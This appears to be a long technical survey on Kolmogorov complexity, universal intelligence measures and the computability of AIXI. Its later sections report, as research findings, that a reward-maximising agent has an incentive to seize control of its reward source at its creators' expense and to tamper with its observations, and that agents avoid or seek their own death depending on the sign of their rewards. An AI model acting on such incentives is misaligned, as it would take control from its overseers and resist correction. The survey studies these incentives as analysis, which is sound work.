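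An agent can come close to the maximum by tossing a fair coin. A million tosses produce a string of complexity at least 999,980 with probability above 1 − 2⁻²⁰. The expected utility is above 999,998, and the best string's complexity exceeds a million by at most a constant. The agent never has to calculate a complexity, and by Chaitin's theorem it could not prove that a given string had such high complexity. For each string length n, some deterministic program does at least as well by containing the best string, but no general method can find that program. An agent that learns from the compressor's score would have no reason to prefer the coin to a pseudo-random generator, since both score about a million.

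### Language models that look for short programs

A language model that writes code can sometimes find a pattern that a compressor misses. In *The KoLMogorov Test*, Yoran, Zheng and colleagues (2025) gave models byte sequences and asked for the shortest Python program that prints each one. The sequences came from speech recordings, Wikipedia text, human DNA and the outputs of small random programs. Natural sequences in the main test were 128 bytes long. Running a program shows whether it is correct, and the length of any correct program is an upper bound on the sequence's Kolmogorov complexity.

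GPT-4o wrote correct programs for 54 per cent of the text sequences, 50 per cent of the DNA and 45 per cent of the synthetic sequences. For Llama 3.1 405B, the figures were 6.5, 25 and 33 per cent. Even the correct programs were usually poor. GPT-4o's were 1.3 to 1.9 times as long as gzip's compressed output, depending on the kind of data. Yoran and colleagues inspected a sample of the correct programs for natural data, and over 95 per cent just repeated the input in some form. They also trained an eight-billion-parameter model on a million pairs of synthetic programs and outputs. It wrote correct programs for 92.5 per cent of new synthetic sequences, but for at most 0.1 per cent of any kind of natural sequence. Its programs for the synthetic sequences were a little over half the length of gzip's output.

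These models date from 2024, so their scores are weak evidence about current models. Yoran and colleagues argue that the test can never saturate, because the search for better upper bounds on the length of the shortest program never ends. But a fixed set of sequences has a best possible score, and models could reach it even if nobody could prove that no shorter programs exist.

### An intelligence score over all environments

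Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, use complexity as a weight instead of a goal. They define intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and score a policy π by

Υ(π) = Σ 2^−K(μ) V(π, μ).

The sum runs over all computable environments μ whose total reward never exceeds 1. K(μ) is the complexity of μ, as in the universal prior, and V(π, μ) is the expected total reward of π in μ. The score is therefore an expected utility under that prior, and the ideal agent AIXI is the policy that maximises it. No program can compute the weights, because they depend on K, which is uncomputable.

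Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, avoid computing K by sampling. Random bits produce short programs more often, so the weights take care of themselves. Their test, the Algorithmic Intelligence Quotient (AIQ), works as follows:

1. Draw random programs in BF, a tiny language by Urban Müller with eight symbols that move along a tape, change a cell, read, write and loop. Legg and Veness add a symbol that writes a random value.
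2. At each step, put the agent's latest actions on the program's input tape. Treat the first symbol it writes as a reward, scaled to lie between −100 and 100, and the next as the observation.
3. Discard any program that takes more than 1,000 computation steps in one cycle.
4. Run each program twice, once with all rewards negated, so that an agent acting at random scores zero.
5. Average the rewards over a fixed number of cycles and then over all the sampled programs.

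Legg and Veness tested most agents on 10,000 programs. With 100,000 cycles per program, the agents ranked as expected. From lowest to highest score, they were random play; Freq, which tracks the average reward of each action and ignores observations; three versions of Q-learning; and MC-AIXI, a computable approximation of AIXI. MC-AIXI learns slowly and did not score highest in shorter runs.

Scores lie between −100 and 100, so with 10,000 independent samples the sampling standard error is at most 1. The error from the step limit is harder to assess. About a tenth of the programs exceeded the limit, and some of them may have needed only a little more time. If an agent scores 50 on the rest, including that tenth could put its score anywhere from 35 to 55. Legg and Veness saw no measurable change when they raised the limit, but no finite test can rule out a change at a much higher limit.

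*Towards an Artificially Intelligent System* (Vadinský, 2016) repeated the experiment. The scores for Freq and the Q-learning agents were all within 1.4 points of the originals. MC-AIXI scored 3.5 points higher in runs of 1,000 cycles and 4.3 points lower in runs of 100,000, but the order of the agents' best scores stayed the same. MC-AIXI's score varied widely with its settings. Across 840 configurations, the average score in the longest runs was 47.5, but one group of poor configurations averaged about 27 and the best group about 52.

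*Towards Evaluating Policy Optimisation Agents Using Algorithmic Intelligence Quotient Test* (Vadinský and Zeman, 2024) uses the test to compare Q-learning with two deep learning methods that adjust a policy directly. Their best scores differed a lot after short training but were similar after enough training. *Initial Evaluation of Deep Q-Learning in the Algorithmic Intelligence Quotient Test* (Vadinský and Dvorák, 2025) extends the test to Q-learning with neural networks.

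One objection is that the universal measure gives too much weight to simple environments. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) notes that almost all environments have a complexity above 100 bits, yet the simpler ones determine nearly the whole score. In the BF sample, almost 40 per cent of the programs had ten symbols or fewer. Legg and Veness thought programs with fewer than five symbols made dull environments, but they could not understand many of those with 30.

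### When the machine decides the ranking

Both K and the sampling procedure depend on a reference machine, the universal machine that runs the programs. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, prove that the choice of this machine can reverse the ranking of agents. If rewards add up to at most 1, then for any agent that always starts with the same action, there is an environment that never gives a reward after that first action and gives a total reward of 1 after any other. A reference machine can be designed to favor this environment. It reads the first ten bits of a program and, if they are all zeros, runs the rest of the program on an ordinary universal machine. Otherwise it produces the special environment. A random program produces the special environment with probability 1,023/1,024, so the chosen agent scores below 0.001, and any agent that starts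 differently scores above 0.999.

The new machine can still run every program, but each one needs ten extra bits. When the task is to print a complex string, ten bits out of a million hardly matter. In the intelligence measure, complexity is in the exponent, so ten extra bits divide an environment's weight by 1,024. A constant bound on the difference between machines is therefore enough to make the choice of machine unimportant for the string task, but not for the ranking.

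A similar reference machine can rank almost any agent at the top for intelligence. If nearly all random programs on the machine produce an environment that gives the maximum reward as long as the agent does nothing, then doing nothing is close to the most intelligent policy. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) states more generally that, for any single environment, some reference machine makes every agent's intelligence score almost equal to the agent's value in that environment.

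Fixing the machine makes good approximations possible, although the score remains uncomputable. Leike and Hutter use discounted rewards, so a program with a finite table of actions can come as close to the top score as we like. Finding the right table is the hard part, as with the halting quiz.

The obvious reply is to exclude contrived machines. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* mentions choosing the universal machine with the fewest states, in line with a suggestion by Legg and Hutter. Leike and Hutter consider requiring that the machine and some standard machine have short interpreters for each other, but this still requires choosing the standard machine. They also discuss Markus Müller's (2010) attempt to derive a natural weighting of machines from how easily they simulate one another, but the weighting he was looking for does not exist.

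Others have tried to say which reference machine would be a natural choice. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) argues that choosing a machine amounts to choosing a way of encoding programs, and that an encoding is easier to defend as natural than a machine. *Ultimate Intelligence Part I* (2015) proposes the physical universe as the reference machine and measures a message's complexity by the volume of the smallest device that can compute it. According to *Kolmogorov Complexity in perspective. Part I* (2010), Andrei Kolmogorov thought that reasonable choices would practically agree on the complexity of *War and Peace*. That is plausible for a long novel, but the intelligence measure gives most weight to short programs, for which a difference of a few bits matters.

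Legg and Veness instead reply that very capable agents will score well on any machine if they can train on sampled environments before the test. In the ten-bit example, the agent would soon learn to avoid the fatal first action. Legg and Veness admit that this does not hold for weaker agents. BF, the first machine they tried, supports their case by ranking the agents in a sensible order. They also reported much the same results with 2, 5, 10 or 20 symbols on the tape. In Vadinský's replication, however, changing the number of symbols altered the order of the agents and hurt MC-AIXI in particular. Vadinský suggests that the agents' settings may have suited the five-symbol version too closely. Vadinský (2018), in *Towards General Evaluation of Intelligent Systems*, still judges the test to be reliable overall, but sensitive to the machine and its settings.

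The most recent proposal, Hernández-Orallo's *Artificiality's First Exam* (2026), uses a language model as the reference machine. Hernández-Orallo argues that this ties complexity to human language and culture, whereas a bare machine has no prior knowledge. The proposal also replaces Kolmogorov complexity with Leonid Levin's measure Kt, which adds the logarithm of a program's running time to its length. Kt is computable because the search for the best program is finite. Once some program has printed x with a total of B bits, a program of length ℓ cannot achieve a lower total if it runs for more than 2^(B − ℓ) steps.

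Each question in the test shows the start of a sequence and asks for the next five terms. One example begins H, H, L, B, B, C, N, O, F and lists the first letters of the chemical symbols in order. The "program" is a hint in English that leads the reference model to the right continuation. Its length is the number of bits needed to encode the hint using the model's probabilities given the visible terms. Its running time is the number of tokens the model processes. A sequence is dropped from the test if a rule of similar length is found that continues it differently.

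With Qwen3-14B, a small open model, as the machine, 51 of 151 sequences passed every filter. Across twelve language models, the rank correlation between a question's Kt and the rate of correct answers was −0.79, so the models tended to do worse on questions with higher Kt. For the strongest model, GPT-5.6 Sol, the fitted success rate fell below a third at 190 bits, and the hardest question had a Kt of 380 bits. These values are upper bounds because, although Kt is computable in principle, the test relies on another language model to propose hints instead of searching through all of them, so a question rated at 380 bits may have a much shorter hint that nobody has found.

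The choice of machine still affects the ranking. With either Qwen3-14B or Phi-4 as the reference, GPT-5.6 Sol comes first and Claude Opus 5 second if we order the models by the difficulty at which their fitted success rate falls to a third. Claude Fable 5.1 is fifth with Qwen3-14B and third with Phi-4. With only 51 and 38 questions, this shift could be chance, but the two reference models also accept different questions and assign them different difficulties.

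## The value function of AIXI

AIXI, which Hutter introduced in 2000, maximises expected discounted reward, using a universal prior as its beliefs about the environment. No policy can score higher on Legg and Hutter's intelligence measure. Discounted reward is computable on histories, and for any error bound there is a time after which rewards change the total by less than that bound. But no program can compute the expected discounted reward, because the prior covers every program.

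*From AGI to ASI* (2026) explains that this top score is an average over all computable environments, so AIXI need not be optimal in any particular one. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) notes that, for some choices of reference machine, AIXI does not learn to act optimally in some computable environments, although researchers once conjectured that it would in all of them.

### From a prefix to an action

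Let h be the prefix before step t. The highest expected value that the agent can reach after h is

V*(h) = (1/Γₜ) lim max Σ … max Σ (γₜrₜ + … + γₘrₘ) ξ(oₜ…oₘ | h, aₜ…aₘ),

where the limit lets m grow without end, each "max" ranges over the next action, and each Σ ranges over the observation that follows it. The other terms are:

- aₖ is the action at step k, oₖ is the observation that follows, and rₖ is the reward contained in oₖ, which lies between 0 and 1.
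- γₖ is the weight on the reward at step k, for example 0.9ᵏ⁻¹. Γₜ is the sum of the weights from step t onwards. Dividing by it makes V* a weighted average of future rewards, so V* also lies between 0 and 1.
- ξ(oₜ…oₘ | h, aₜ…aₘ) is the probability of those observations if the agent takes those actions, given what it has already seen. The underlying mixture ξ averages the probabilities from every environment ν with weight 2^−K(ν).

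AIXI works out this value for each action it could take at step t and picks the action with the highest.

The maxima and sums alternate because the agent sees each observation before it chooses again. Suppose two environments are equally likely. In one, the left lever always gives a reward of 1 and the right lever gives 0; in the other, the rewards are swapped. If the agent had to choose both pulls in advance, it could expect a total reward of 1. But the first pull reveals which lever gives the reward, so the agent can expect 0.5 from the first pull and 1 from the second. The formula therefore includes the value of gaining information.

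Some of the environments in the mixture are programs that at some step run forever without printing the next observation, so the probabilities of the possible next observations can add up to less than 1. *Solomonoff Induction* (Sterkenburg, 2026) explains why the theory keeps these programs. No program can list all and only the environments that always produce a next observation, and a prior that covered all of those would not itself be computable. If we also include environments that may stop producing observations, a program can list all the environments and approximate their mixture from below.

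In a known environment that is computable and always answers, a program can still calculate V* to any accuracy by stopping at a horizon.

### How uncomputable the agent is

To choose an action, AIXI needs the conditional form of its prior, which is the probability of what comes next given what came before. This is a fraction, and a program can approximate its numerator and denominator only from below. Suppose that the programs found so far give a string x a probability of 4/64, and x followed by a 1 a probability of 3/64. The estimated probability of a 1 is 3/4. If a four-bit program is found that prints x followed by a 0, only the denominator rises, and the estimate falls to 3/8. If another four-bit program is found that prints x followed by a 1, both rise, and the estimate increases to 7/12. Leike and Hutter (2015) prove in *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking*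 that the conditional form is limit computable but neither lower nor upper semicomputable.

The policies can be even harder. The levels below come from that paper and from Leike and Hutter's companion paper on AIXI, and they apply to an agent with discounted rewards and no final step. "Iterative" and "recursive" refer to two definitions of value, and the formula above is the iterative one.

| Object | Level | What an ordinary program can do |
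|---|---|---|
| Universal prior | Σ₁ | approximate it from below |
| Conditional form of the prior | Δ₂ | make guesses that settle |
| Optimal AIXI, iterative | Δ₄ | for some reference machines, no guesses settle |
| ε-optimal AIXI, iterative | Δ₃ | for some reference machines, no guesses settle |
| Optimal AIXI, recursive | Δ₃ | left open |
| ε-optimal AIXI, recursive | Δ₂ | make guesses that settle |

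A problem is in Δ₃ if a program with a halting oracle could make guesses that settle on the right answer. Δ₄ is defined the same way, except that the oracle also decides whether programs with a halting oracle halt. For the policies, the table gives the level that Leike and Hutter prove sufficient, but a lower level might be enough for some reference machine.

In these results, a policy is ε-optimal only if its value is within ε of the best value after every prefix. A finite table of actions can come close to the top intelligence score, but it does not meet this stricter requirement, because it cannot cover every prefix.

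### Two actions that may be tied

Suppose the agent must choose between a left and a right lever, and a program improves its estimates of their values in stages. Each time it credits another environment, one lever moves ahead of the other:

| Stage | Left | Right | Lever with the higher estimate | Choice with a tolerance of 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.250 | 0 | left | left |
| 2 | 0.250 | 0.375 | right | right |
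| 3 | 0.438 | 0.375 | left | left |
| 4 | 0.438 | 0.469 | right | right |
| 5 | 0.484 | 0.469 | left | left |
| 6 | 0.484 | 0.492 | right | left |
| 7 | 0.496 | 0.492 | left | left |
| 8 | 0.496 | 0.498 | right | left |

If this pattern continues, both values converge to 0.5, so either lever is optimal. But a program that always names the lever with the higher estimate changes its answer at every stage and never settles. It cannot avoid this by detecting the tie, because at any finite stage the estimates are also compatible with a small difference that has not yet appeared. This is why an exactly optimal policy can be one level higher in the hierarchy than the values. Leike and Hutter show that some optimal policy is at most one level higher. For certain environments, if ties always go to the same action, no program whose guesses eventually settle can compute the optimal policy.

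The last column shows how accepting a slightly worse action helps. The program changes its choice only if the other lever's estimated value is higher by more than 0.01. It switches to the left lever at stage 5 and never switches again. A program with this kind of rule eventually stops switching whenever the estimates converge. Once all the estimates are close to their limits, each further switch must raise the true value by some minimum amount, so there can be only finitely many.

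Small losses from individual actions add up over the agent's lifetime. If every action is within δ of the best and the agent discounts geometrically with factor γ, the whole policy can fall short of optimal by up to δ/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.99, a total loss of at most 0.01 therefore requires a tolerance of 0.0001 per action. Leike and Hutter's proof uses ε itself as the tolerance for each action, which is too large, but a smaller tolerance fixes the proof. They also point out that ε can shrink towards zero over time at any computable rate, so the agent's choices can get arbitrarily close to optimal.

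Once the choice has settled, nothing in the computation shows that it is final. At stage 1,000, a short program that has been running since the start may print its next reward and raise the estimated value of the right lever to 0.6. The first eight rows of the table would be the same whether or not this happens.

For some reference machines, no method could give such a sign. Leike and Hutter design a reference machine whose prior gives a large weight to the following environment. Once the observations specify a number n, a safe action gives a reward of 0.5. A risky action gives a reward of 1 if the nth program halts, and otherwise the environment stops producing output. The weights make the right action better by at least 1/8, so a policy that stays within 1/9 of optimal after every prefix must determine, for every n, whether the nth program halts. A program can answer "safe" until the nth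 program halts and "risky" from then on, but, as with the halting quiz, it cannot always determine whether its current answer is final.

### Rewards before the end

The iterative formula multiplies the total reward up to step m by the probability that the environment is still running at step m, then takes the limit as m grows, so only futures that last forever count. Leike and Hutter give an example in which this is clearly not what we want. One action gives a reward of 1, after which the environment ends. Another gives a reward of 0.01, after which the environment continues forever with no further reward. An agent using the iterative definition chooses the second action.

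The iterative definition also makes values harder to approximate. Suppose that after a risky action the environment runs some program P on input 1, gives a reward of 1 when P halts, then runs P on input 2, and so on. A safe action gives a reward of 0.5 at every step. Under the iterative definition, the risky action has value 1 if P halts on every input and 0 otherwise. Whether P halts on every input is the Π₂ question from the first section, and no program can make guesses that always settle on the right answer to it. Accepting an ε-optimal action does not help, because the risky action's two possible values are far apart.

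In the recursive definition, the value today is the weighted average of today's reward and the value tomorrow, multiplied by the probability of each observation and summed. Written out, it is

W(h) = (1/Γₜ) Σₖ Σ γₖrₖ ξ(oₜ…oₖ | h, aₜ…aₖ)

for a given policy, where k runs over all steps from t onwards and the inner sum covers the possible observations up to step k. Each reward now counts with the probability that the environment lasts long enough to pay it. What happens later makes no difference. With γ = 0.9, if P halts on the first ten inputs but not on the eleventh, the risky action is worth 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.65. A program can choose it as soon as P has halted on seven inputs, since 1 − 0.9⁷ is already above 0.5.

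Because rewards are never negative, looking further ahead never lowers the sum. A program can therefore approximate the product of W(h), Γₜ and the prior probability of h's observations from below. Γₜ and the prior probability can also be approximated from below, so W(h) is limit computable, like the conditional prior. Adding a tolerance for near-ties gives a limit computable agent that is ε-optimal after every prefix. Wyeth and Hutter note that this construction needs only a limit computable value function, so a value function that can be approximated from below would not directly make the agent any more computable.

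Similarly, if we remove the contribution of every program that prints only finitely many symbols, the universal prior is no longer limit computable for some reference machines. Giving the agent a fixed lifetime also avoids the problem, because then it only matters whether the environment lasts until the final step. In that case, ε-optimal AIXI is limit computable even under the iterative definition.

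The recursive definition treats the end of the environment like an endless run of zero rewards. Leike and Hutter do not argue about whether an agent should believe that its environment might end. They adopt the definition because it gives the expected reward and is easier to approximate.

A limit computable agent that is near-optimal under its prior may still explore too little to learn its environment. Tor Lattimore addressed this with BayesExp, which adds phases of deliberate exploration to AIXI. Leike and Hutter construct a limit computable version of BayesExp in their paper on knowledge-seeking. In every computable environment, the gap between this version's value and the best possible value goes to zero when averaged over time.

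### What a halting agent can promise

An agent that has to act by a deadline cannot wait for its guesses to converge, so any policy we can run must be computable. Leike and Hutter prove that exact AIXI is not computable for any reference machine. If it were, we could write an environment that simulates AIXI and gives reward 0 as long as the agent does what AIXI would do, but reward 1 at every step once the agent does anything else. Since this environment is a program, it has some positive weight w in the prior. AIXI would learn to predict the zeros, and the value it expected from its own policy would eventually drop below w. But the expected value of deviating is at least w, because the probability of being in this environment is at least w. AIXI would therefore deviate from its own policy, which is a contradiction.

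The same kind of environment can be built around any deterministic computable policy. If the policy's program is ℓ bits long, the environment needs a fixed number c of extra bits. After a long enough run of zeros, the policy's expected value is therefore below the best attainable by at least about 2^−(ℓ+c). For a thousand-bit program, this loss is negligible when averaged over the prior, but in the environment itself the policy earns 0 forever when it could have earned 1.

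Hutter's own computable version, AIXItl, limits the agent to programs of at most l bits that run for at most t steps per action. Each program must output an action together with a claim about the value it will achieve. AIXItl works as follows:

1. Search through all proofs up to a certain length for proofs that a program never overestimates its own value.
2. Discard every program that has no such proof or is longer than l bits.
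3. Before each action, run the remaining programs for t steps each.
4. Take the action of the program that claims the highest value.

This is like the cautious cut-off for the button, since an estimate may be too low but never too high. AIXItl's estimate is at least as high as that of every program within its limits that has a short enough proof that it never overestimates. This guarantee applies only to the estimates, not to the reward that AIXItl earns. A program can give an estimate of 0.9 today and only 0.1 tomorrow without overestimating either time. AIXItl may then switch to a program whose estimate is 0.2 and whose true value is no higher than that. AIXItl also requires an enormous amount of computation. There are about 10³⁰ programs of 100 bits, and it may have to run a large share of them before every action.

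In 2011, Joel Veness and colleagues made a version of AIXI that runs on ordinary computers. Their MC-AIXI, which did well in Legg and Veness's test, replaces both uncomputable parts of the formula. It uses context trees, which predict the next bit from the last few bits, instead of all programs. A method called context-tree weighting averages over all trees up to some depth, giving more weight to smaller ones. There are 458,330 trees of depth five or less, but the method updates the whole average by changing just six nodes for each new bit. MC-AIXI also samples possible futures instead of computing the full tree of maxima and sums, concentrating on the actions that have looked best so far.

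With enough samples, this search converges to the best action for the agent's model over a fixed number of steps. The model's predictions converge to the truth if some tree of the allowed depth describes the environment. Neither result concerns the universal prior. Suppose a light switches between on and off every 100 steps, and the trees use only the last 20 steps. A very short program can predict this light perfectly, but once the light has been the same for 20 steps, the model has no information about how close the next switch is. It gives a switch a probability of about 1/81 at every step until the switch comes, however many switches are in its history.

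In 2024, Jordi Grau-Moya and colleagues trained neural networks to imitate universal prediction, using data generated by running random programs for a limited number of steps. *From AGI to ASI* still describes the available algorithms for approaching AIXI as impractical, but says they suggest that universal intelligence can rise steadily with more computation and data.

### An agent that believes in agents like itself

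AIXI's prior covers computable environments, but AIXI is itself uncomputable, so the prior does not cover an environment that contains a second AIXI. Game theorists call a version of this the grain of truth problem. For each player to learn how the others play, its prior must give positive probability, a "grain of truth", to what they actually do. But the others choose best responses to their own beliefs, and a class of strategies rarely contains the best responses to beliefs about that same class.

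*Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) solves the problem with reflective oracles, the imaginary devices that appeared in the procrastination paradox. A program can query the oracle on whether the probability that some program outputs a given symbol is above or below p. If the probability is exactly p, the oracle may answer at random, which prevents contradictions. For example, a program might query the oracle on whether it is more likely to output A or B, then output the less likely one. The oracle answers with a fair coin toss, so the program outputs each symbol with probability 1/2.

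The random answers also deal with ties. To compare two actions, the agent writes a program that outputs A with probability ½(1 + V(A) − V(B)), where V(A) and V(B) are the values of the actions, and asks the oracle whether this probability is above ½. If A is better by 0.2, the probability is 0.6, and the oracle always answers yes. If the actions are tied, the probability is exactly ½ and the answer may be random, but either action is optimal, so the agent doesn't need to detect the tie.

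The original proof that reflective oracles exist gave no way to approximate one, but some are limit computable. Using such an oracle, Wyeth and colleagues obtain a limit computable policy that is exactly optimal, not just ε-optimal, for a prior that covers every computable environment that always produces an output. This prior differs from AIXI's because its environments can query the oracle too, and the oracle fills in the missing probabilities of programs that might stop producing output.

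The class contains its own best responses, so agents of this type can learn about one another. In matching pennies, for example, one player wins if two coins show the same side and the other wins if they differ. In equilibrium both players choose at random. A player who maximises expected utility will do that only if heads and tails have exactly the same value, so the equilibrium depends on the kind of tie that was a problem for AIXI.

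When the players do not know the game, Wyeth and colleagues have them use Thompson sampling. Each player draws an environment at random from its current beliefs, follows the best policy for that environment for a while, and then draws again. For any computable game and any ε, the probability that a player's policy is within ε of a best response goes to 1. The strategies are limit computable, so this result has the same weakness as before: no program can tell how good the current guess at the next action is. Wyeth and colleagues also find it hard to justify assuming that all the players consult the same oracle, except perhaps when the players are members of a common culture or parts of a single mind.

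The same tools apply to Self-AIXI, which Elliot Catt and colleagues proposed in 2023. Self-AIXI predicts its own future actions just as it predicts the environment, instead of planning them, and takes the action it expects to be best if it then behaves as predicted. The earlier argument that Self-AIXI converges to AIXI required the agent's own policy to be among those it considered possible, but nobody had constructed a class of policies for which this was true. The policies that use a reflective oracle form such a class. The argument also requires a condition on how the agent behaves after actions it would not normally take, and this condition has not been proved.

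### Neth's dilemma

In *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (2022), the philosopher Sven Neth argues that two defenses of the universal prior are in tension. The first is the standard reply to the objection that the prior depends on an arbitrary reference machine. Any two universal priors give some weight to every computable source of data, so if the data come from such a source, both sets of predictions converge to the true probabilities, and therefore to each other. The second defense is that programs can approximate the prior even though it is uncomputable. The two conflict, according to Neth, because computable approximations do not always converge to one another.

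The reason goes back to an argument Hilary Putnam published in 1963 against Rudolf Carnap's inductive logic. For any computable method that gives a probability for the next bit, we can write a program that runs the method and always prints a bit to which the method gave a probability of at most ½. The method never learns to predict this sequence, although the sequence is computable. By a bound that Leike gives, if the program is 10,000 bits long, a true universal prior makes fewer than 14,000 mistakes on the same sequence and then predicts it correctly forever.

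Two approximations can therefore keep making different predictions from the same data, however much of it they receive. For the light that switches every 100 steps, a predictor with context trees of depth 20 continues to give each switch a probability of about 1/81. A predictor with trees of depth 200 has the last switch in its context, so it learns to give the next one a probability close to 1. Choosing between these predictors requires some justification other than more data.

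A computable predictor cannot escape Putnam's argument by running the approximations for longer as the data accumulate. For any fixed data, each approximation eventually comes close to the prior it approximates, but the predictor has to stop at some point and make a prediction. As Sterkenburg points out, if a computable rule decides when to stop, the whole procedure is computable, and Putnam's argument applies to it. This is true even if the rule allows 2ᵗ steps for the tth prediction. If no computable rule decides, it is misleading to say that the ideal prior is within reach of computation.

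A more modest reply is that approximations converge to each other on any source that both cover. For example, two mixtures of context trees with depths of 150 and 200 will converge to the same predictions about the light. This preserves part of the original defence, but only for people who already agree on which sources to cover, and the universal prior was supposed to make that agreement unnecessary.

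Solomonoff thought of the universal prior as a gold standard that real methods can approach but not reach. Philosophers say something similar about ideal norms of rationality that no human could satisfy. Sterkenburg finds this too weak to guide anyone, because for any computable method, there is a universal machine and a limit on computation for which that method counts as an approximation to the universal prior. An argument that a particular machine is the natural choice could rule out such machines, but it could not rest on the convergence property, which every universal prior has equally. It would look much like an ordinary argument for assuming that some patterns are more likely than others.

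The dilemma is worse for AIXI than for prediction, because with some reference machines even exact AIXI can act badly forever. Its predictions converge only for the actions it takes, and it may never try the actions that would correct its beliefs. Convergence therefore doesn't fully justify an arbitrary prior for an agent, even without approximation.

Computable mixtures still have a weaker guarantee that holds for every sequence of data. Suppose we score each prediction by the negative base-2 logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened, and add up the scores. A mixture's total never exceeds that of any method in it by more than log₂(1/w), where w is that method's starting weight. A method with a weight of one in a million can therefore beat the mixture by at most 20 bits, however long the data. The guarantee covers only the methods in the mixture. Sterkenburg concludes that designers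 would do better to study the assumptions behind their methods, and which data those methods suit, than to aim at universality.

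## AIXI with a utility function other than reward

AIXI's prior covers every program, but its goal is always to maximise the reward that arrives with its observations. Wyeth argues in *The AIXI perspective on AI Safety* (2026) that an agent which pursues only this signal is clearly not friendly. It has a reason to seize control of whatever issues the rewards, even at its creators' expense. Decision theory also allows many preferences that are not sums of rewards. For example, Laurent Orseau's knowledge-seeking agents assign higher utility to more surprising observations.

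In 2012 Alex Mennen proposed a version of AIXI whose utility depends on the program that generates the world and on the agent's actions, so the agent would gain nothing by faking its own observations. Hibbard's *Self-Modeling Agents Evolving in Our Finite Universe* (2014) summarizes a similar proposal from 2012, in which the designers define utility by a procedure that the agent applies to its learned model of the environment.

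Wyeth and Hutter keep the utility function on histories of actions and observations, but let it be any continuous function. The agent still has an incentive to tamper with its observations, since a history contains only what the agent does and sees. Wyeth says in *AIXI with general utility functions* (2025) that a safe and useful utility function is probably not easy to write down. The paper deals with the earlier problem of how to define expected utility when the agent's probabilities do not add up to 1.

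### Probability that goes missing

AIXI's probabilities can add up to less than 1 because its prior includes programs that at some point stop producing observations. Fix a policy, and let ν(x) be the probability that the history begins with the prefix x. The probability that goes missing at x is

L(x) = ν(x) − Σ ν(xy),

where y ranges over the possible next steps, each an action and the observation that follows it. Wyeth and Hutter call L(x) the semimeasure loss, because a semimeasure is a probability assignment that may lose probability in this way.

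Suppose the first observation is A with probability 0.5 and B with probability 0.3, so 0.2 of the probability is missing at the start. The utility is 10 if the history begins with A and 4 if it begins with B, whatever comes later. The agent's expected utility depends on what happens in the remaining fifth of cases.

One answer is that the history ends there, which researchers usually call the agent's death. Wyeth and Hutter prove that exactly one probability distribution over finite and infinite histories fits this reading. This distribution gives each finite history x probability L(x). Expected utility is then an ordinary average, but the utility function must also assign values to finite histories. If an empty history is worth 0, the agent's expected utility in the example is 0.5 × 10 + 0.3 × 4 = 6.2.

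The other answer is that the history continues, but the agent has no idea how. The missing 0.2 may belong to A, to B or partly to each, so the agent's beliefs form a set of probability distributions, which the philosopher Isaac Levi called a credal set, instead of a single distribution. Probability that goes missing at x can only move to continuations of x, so the agent's ignorance is limited to what follows x.

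### Death as a reward of zero

*Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Martin, Everitt and Hutter, 2016) proves that, under the recursive definition of value, dying is equivalent to entering a state that gives a reward of 0 at every later step. The value of 0 for death follows from the formula for expected reward, so nobody has to program it in.

Zero is the worst possible reward if rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the best if they lie between −1 and 0. Martin and colleagues show that an agent that knows its environment avoids certain death if rewards are non-negative (provided some other action has a value above zero), and seeks it if they are all negative. They tentatively suggest using negative rewards as a tripwire, so that an agent would destroy itself once it became capable enough, but admit that such an agent would itself be dangerous.

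Wyeth and Hutter's "perilous" environment shows how the possibility of death affects a choice. Action 1 always gives a reward of 1. Action 2 ends the environment with probability 1/2 and otherwise gives a reward of 2. The reward at step t has weight 2⁻ᵗ. An agent that always takes action 1 gets

1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = 1.

An agent that always takes action 2 has a chance of 2⁻ᵗ of surviving to collect the reward at step t, so its expected total is

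2 × (1/4 + 1/16 + 1/64 + …) = 2/3.

The safe policy is better, but subtracting 3 from both rewards reverses the ranking, because the safe policy is then worth −2 and the risky one −1/3. If every history were endless, subtracting the same number from all rewards would lower every policy's value by the same amount and leave the ranking unchanged.

The longer the agent survives, the safer it also believes it is, even if the danger is constant. Suppose the true environment has a 1 per cent chance of ending at each step, and the prior also contains an otherwise identical environment that never ends. Each step the agent survives multiplies the odds of the dangerous version by 0.99, so after 1,000 steps those odds have fallen by a factor of about 23,000. Only the agent's death would be evidence for the dangerous version, and the agent cannot learn from that. Martin and colleagues prove that, as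 long as AIXI survives, its estimate of the chance of dying at the next step goes to zero, however large the true chance is.

This applies only to the actions AIXI takes. If it never jumps off a cliff, its observations fit a world where the jump is fatal just as well as one where it is harmless, so it may keep believing that jumping would kill it. The agent's treatment of missing probability therefore matters most early on and for actions it has not tried.

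Wyeth and Hutter know of no strong argument that missing probability tends to match the chance of death. A program may get stuck at a point in the history where nothing dangerous is happening. An agent whose hardware is about to be destroyed might predict an endless run of blank observations, in which case no probability goes missing.

### The worst continuation

An agent with a credal set needs a rule for reducing many expected utilities to one number. The cautious rule takes the lowest. In the example with A and B, assigning all of the missing 0.2 to B gives the lowest expected utility, 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 4 = 7.

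The Choquet integral, which the mathematician Gustave Choquet introduced in 1954, gives the same number without a search through the set. For a non-negative utility function u, it is

∫ ν(u ≥ b) db,

where b runs from 0 upwards and ν(u ≥ b) is the probability that the utility is certain to be at least b. If no probability is missing, this is the ordinary expected utility. In the example, every history is worth at least 4, so levels up to 4 count in full and contribute 4. Only histories that begin with A exceed 4, so the levels from 4 to 10 count with probability 0.5 and contribute 3. The total is 7.

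Wyeth and Hutter also show how to write the pessimistic value as an ordinary average over finite and endless histories. They assign each finite history x the value m(x), the lowest utility of any endless history that begins with x, and then take the expected utility as if the history might really end. The cautious cut-off for the button assigns a value to an unfinished history in the same way. So an agent under the death reading could always have the pessimistic value, given suitable utilities for finite histories. The converse fails, because an agent might value dying early at more or less than the worst continuation of its history.

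The two readings agree when rewards are discounted, non-negative and can be 0. The worst continuation then gives a reward of 0 forever, as death does, and the Choquet integral equals the recursive value that Leike and Hutter used for AIXI.

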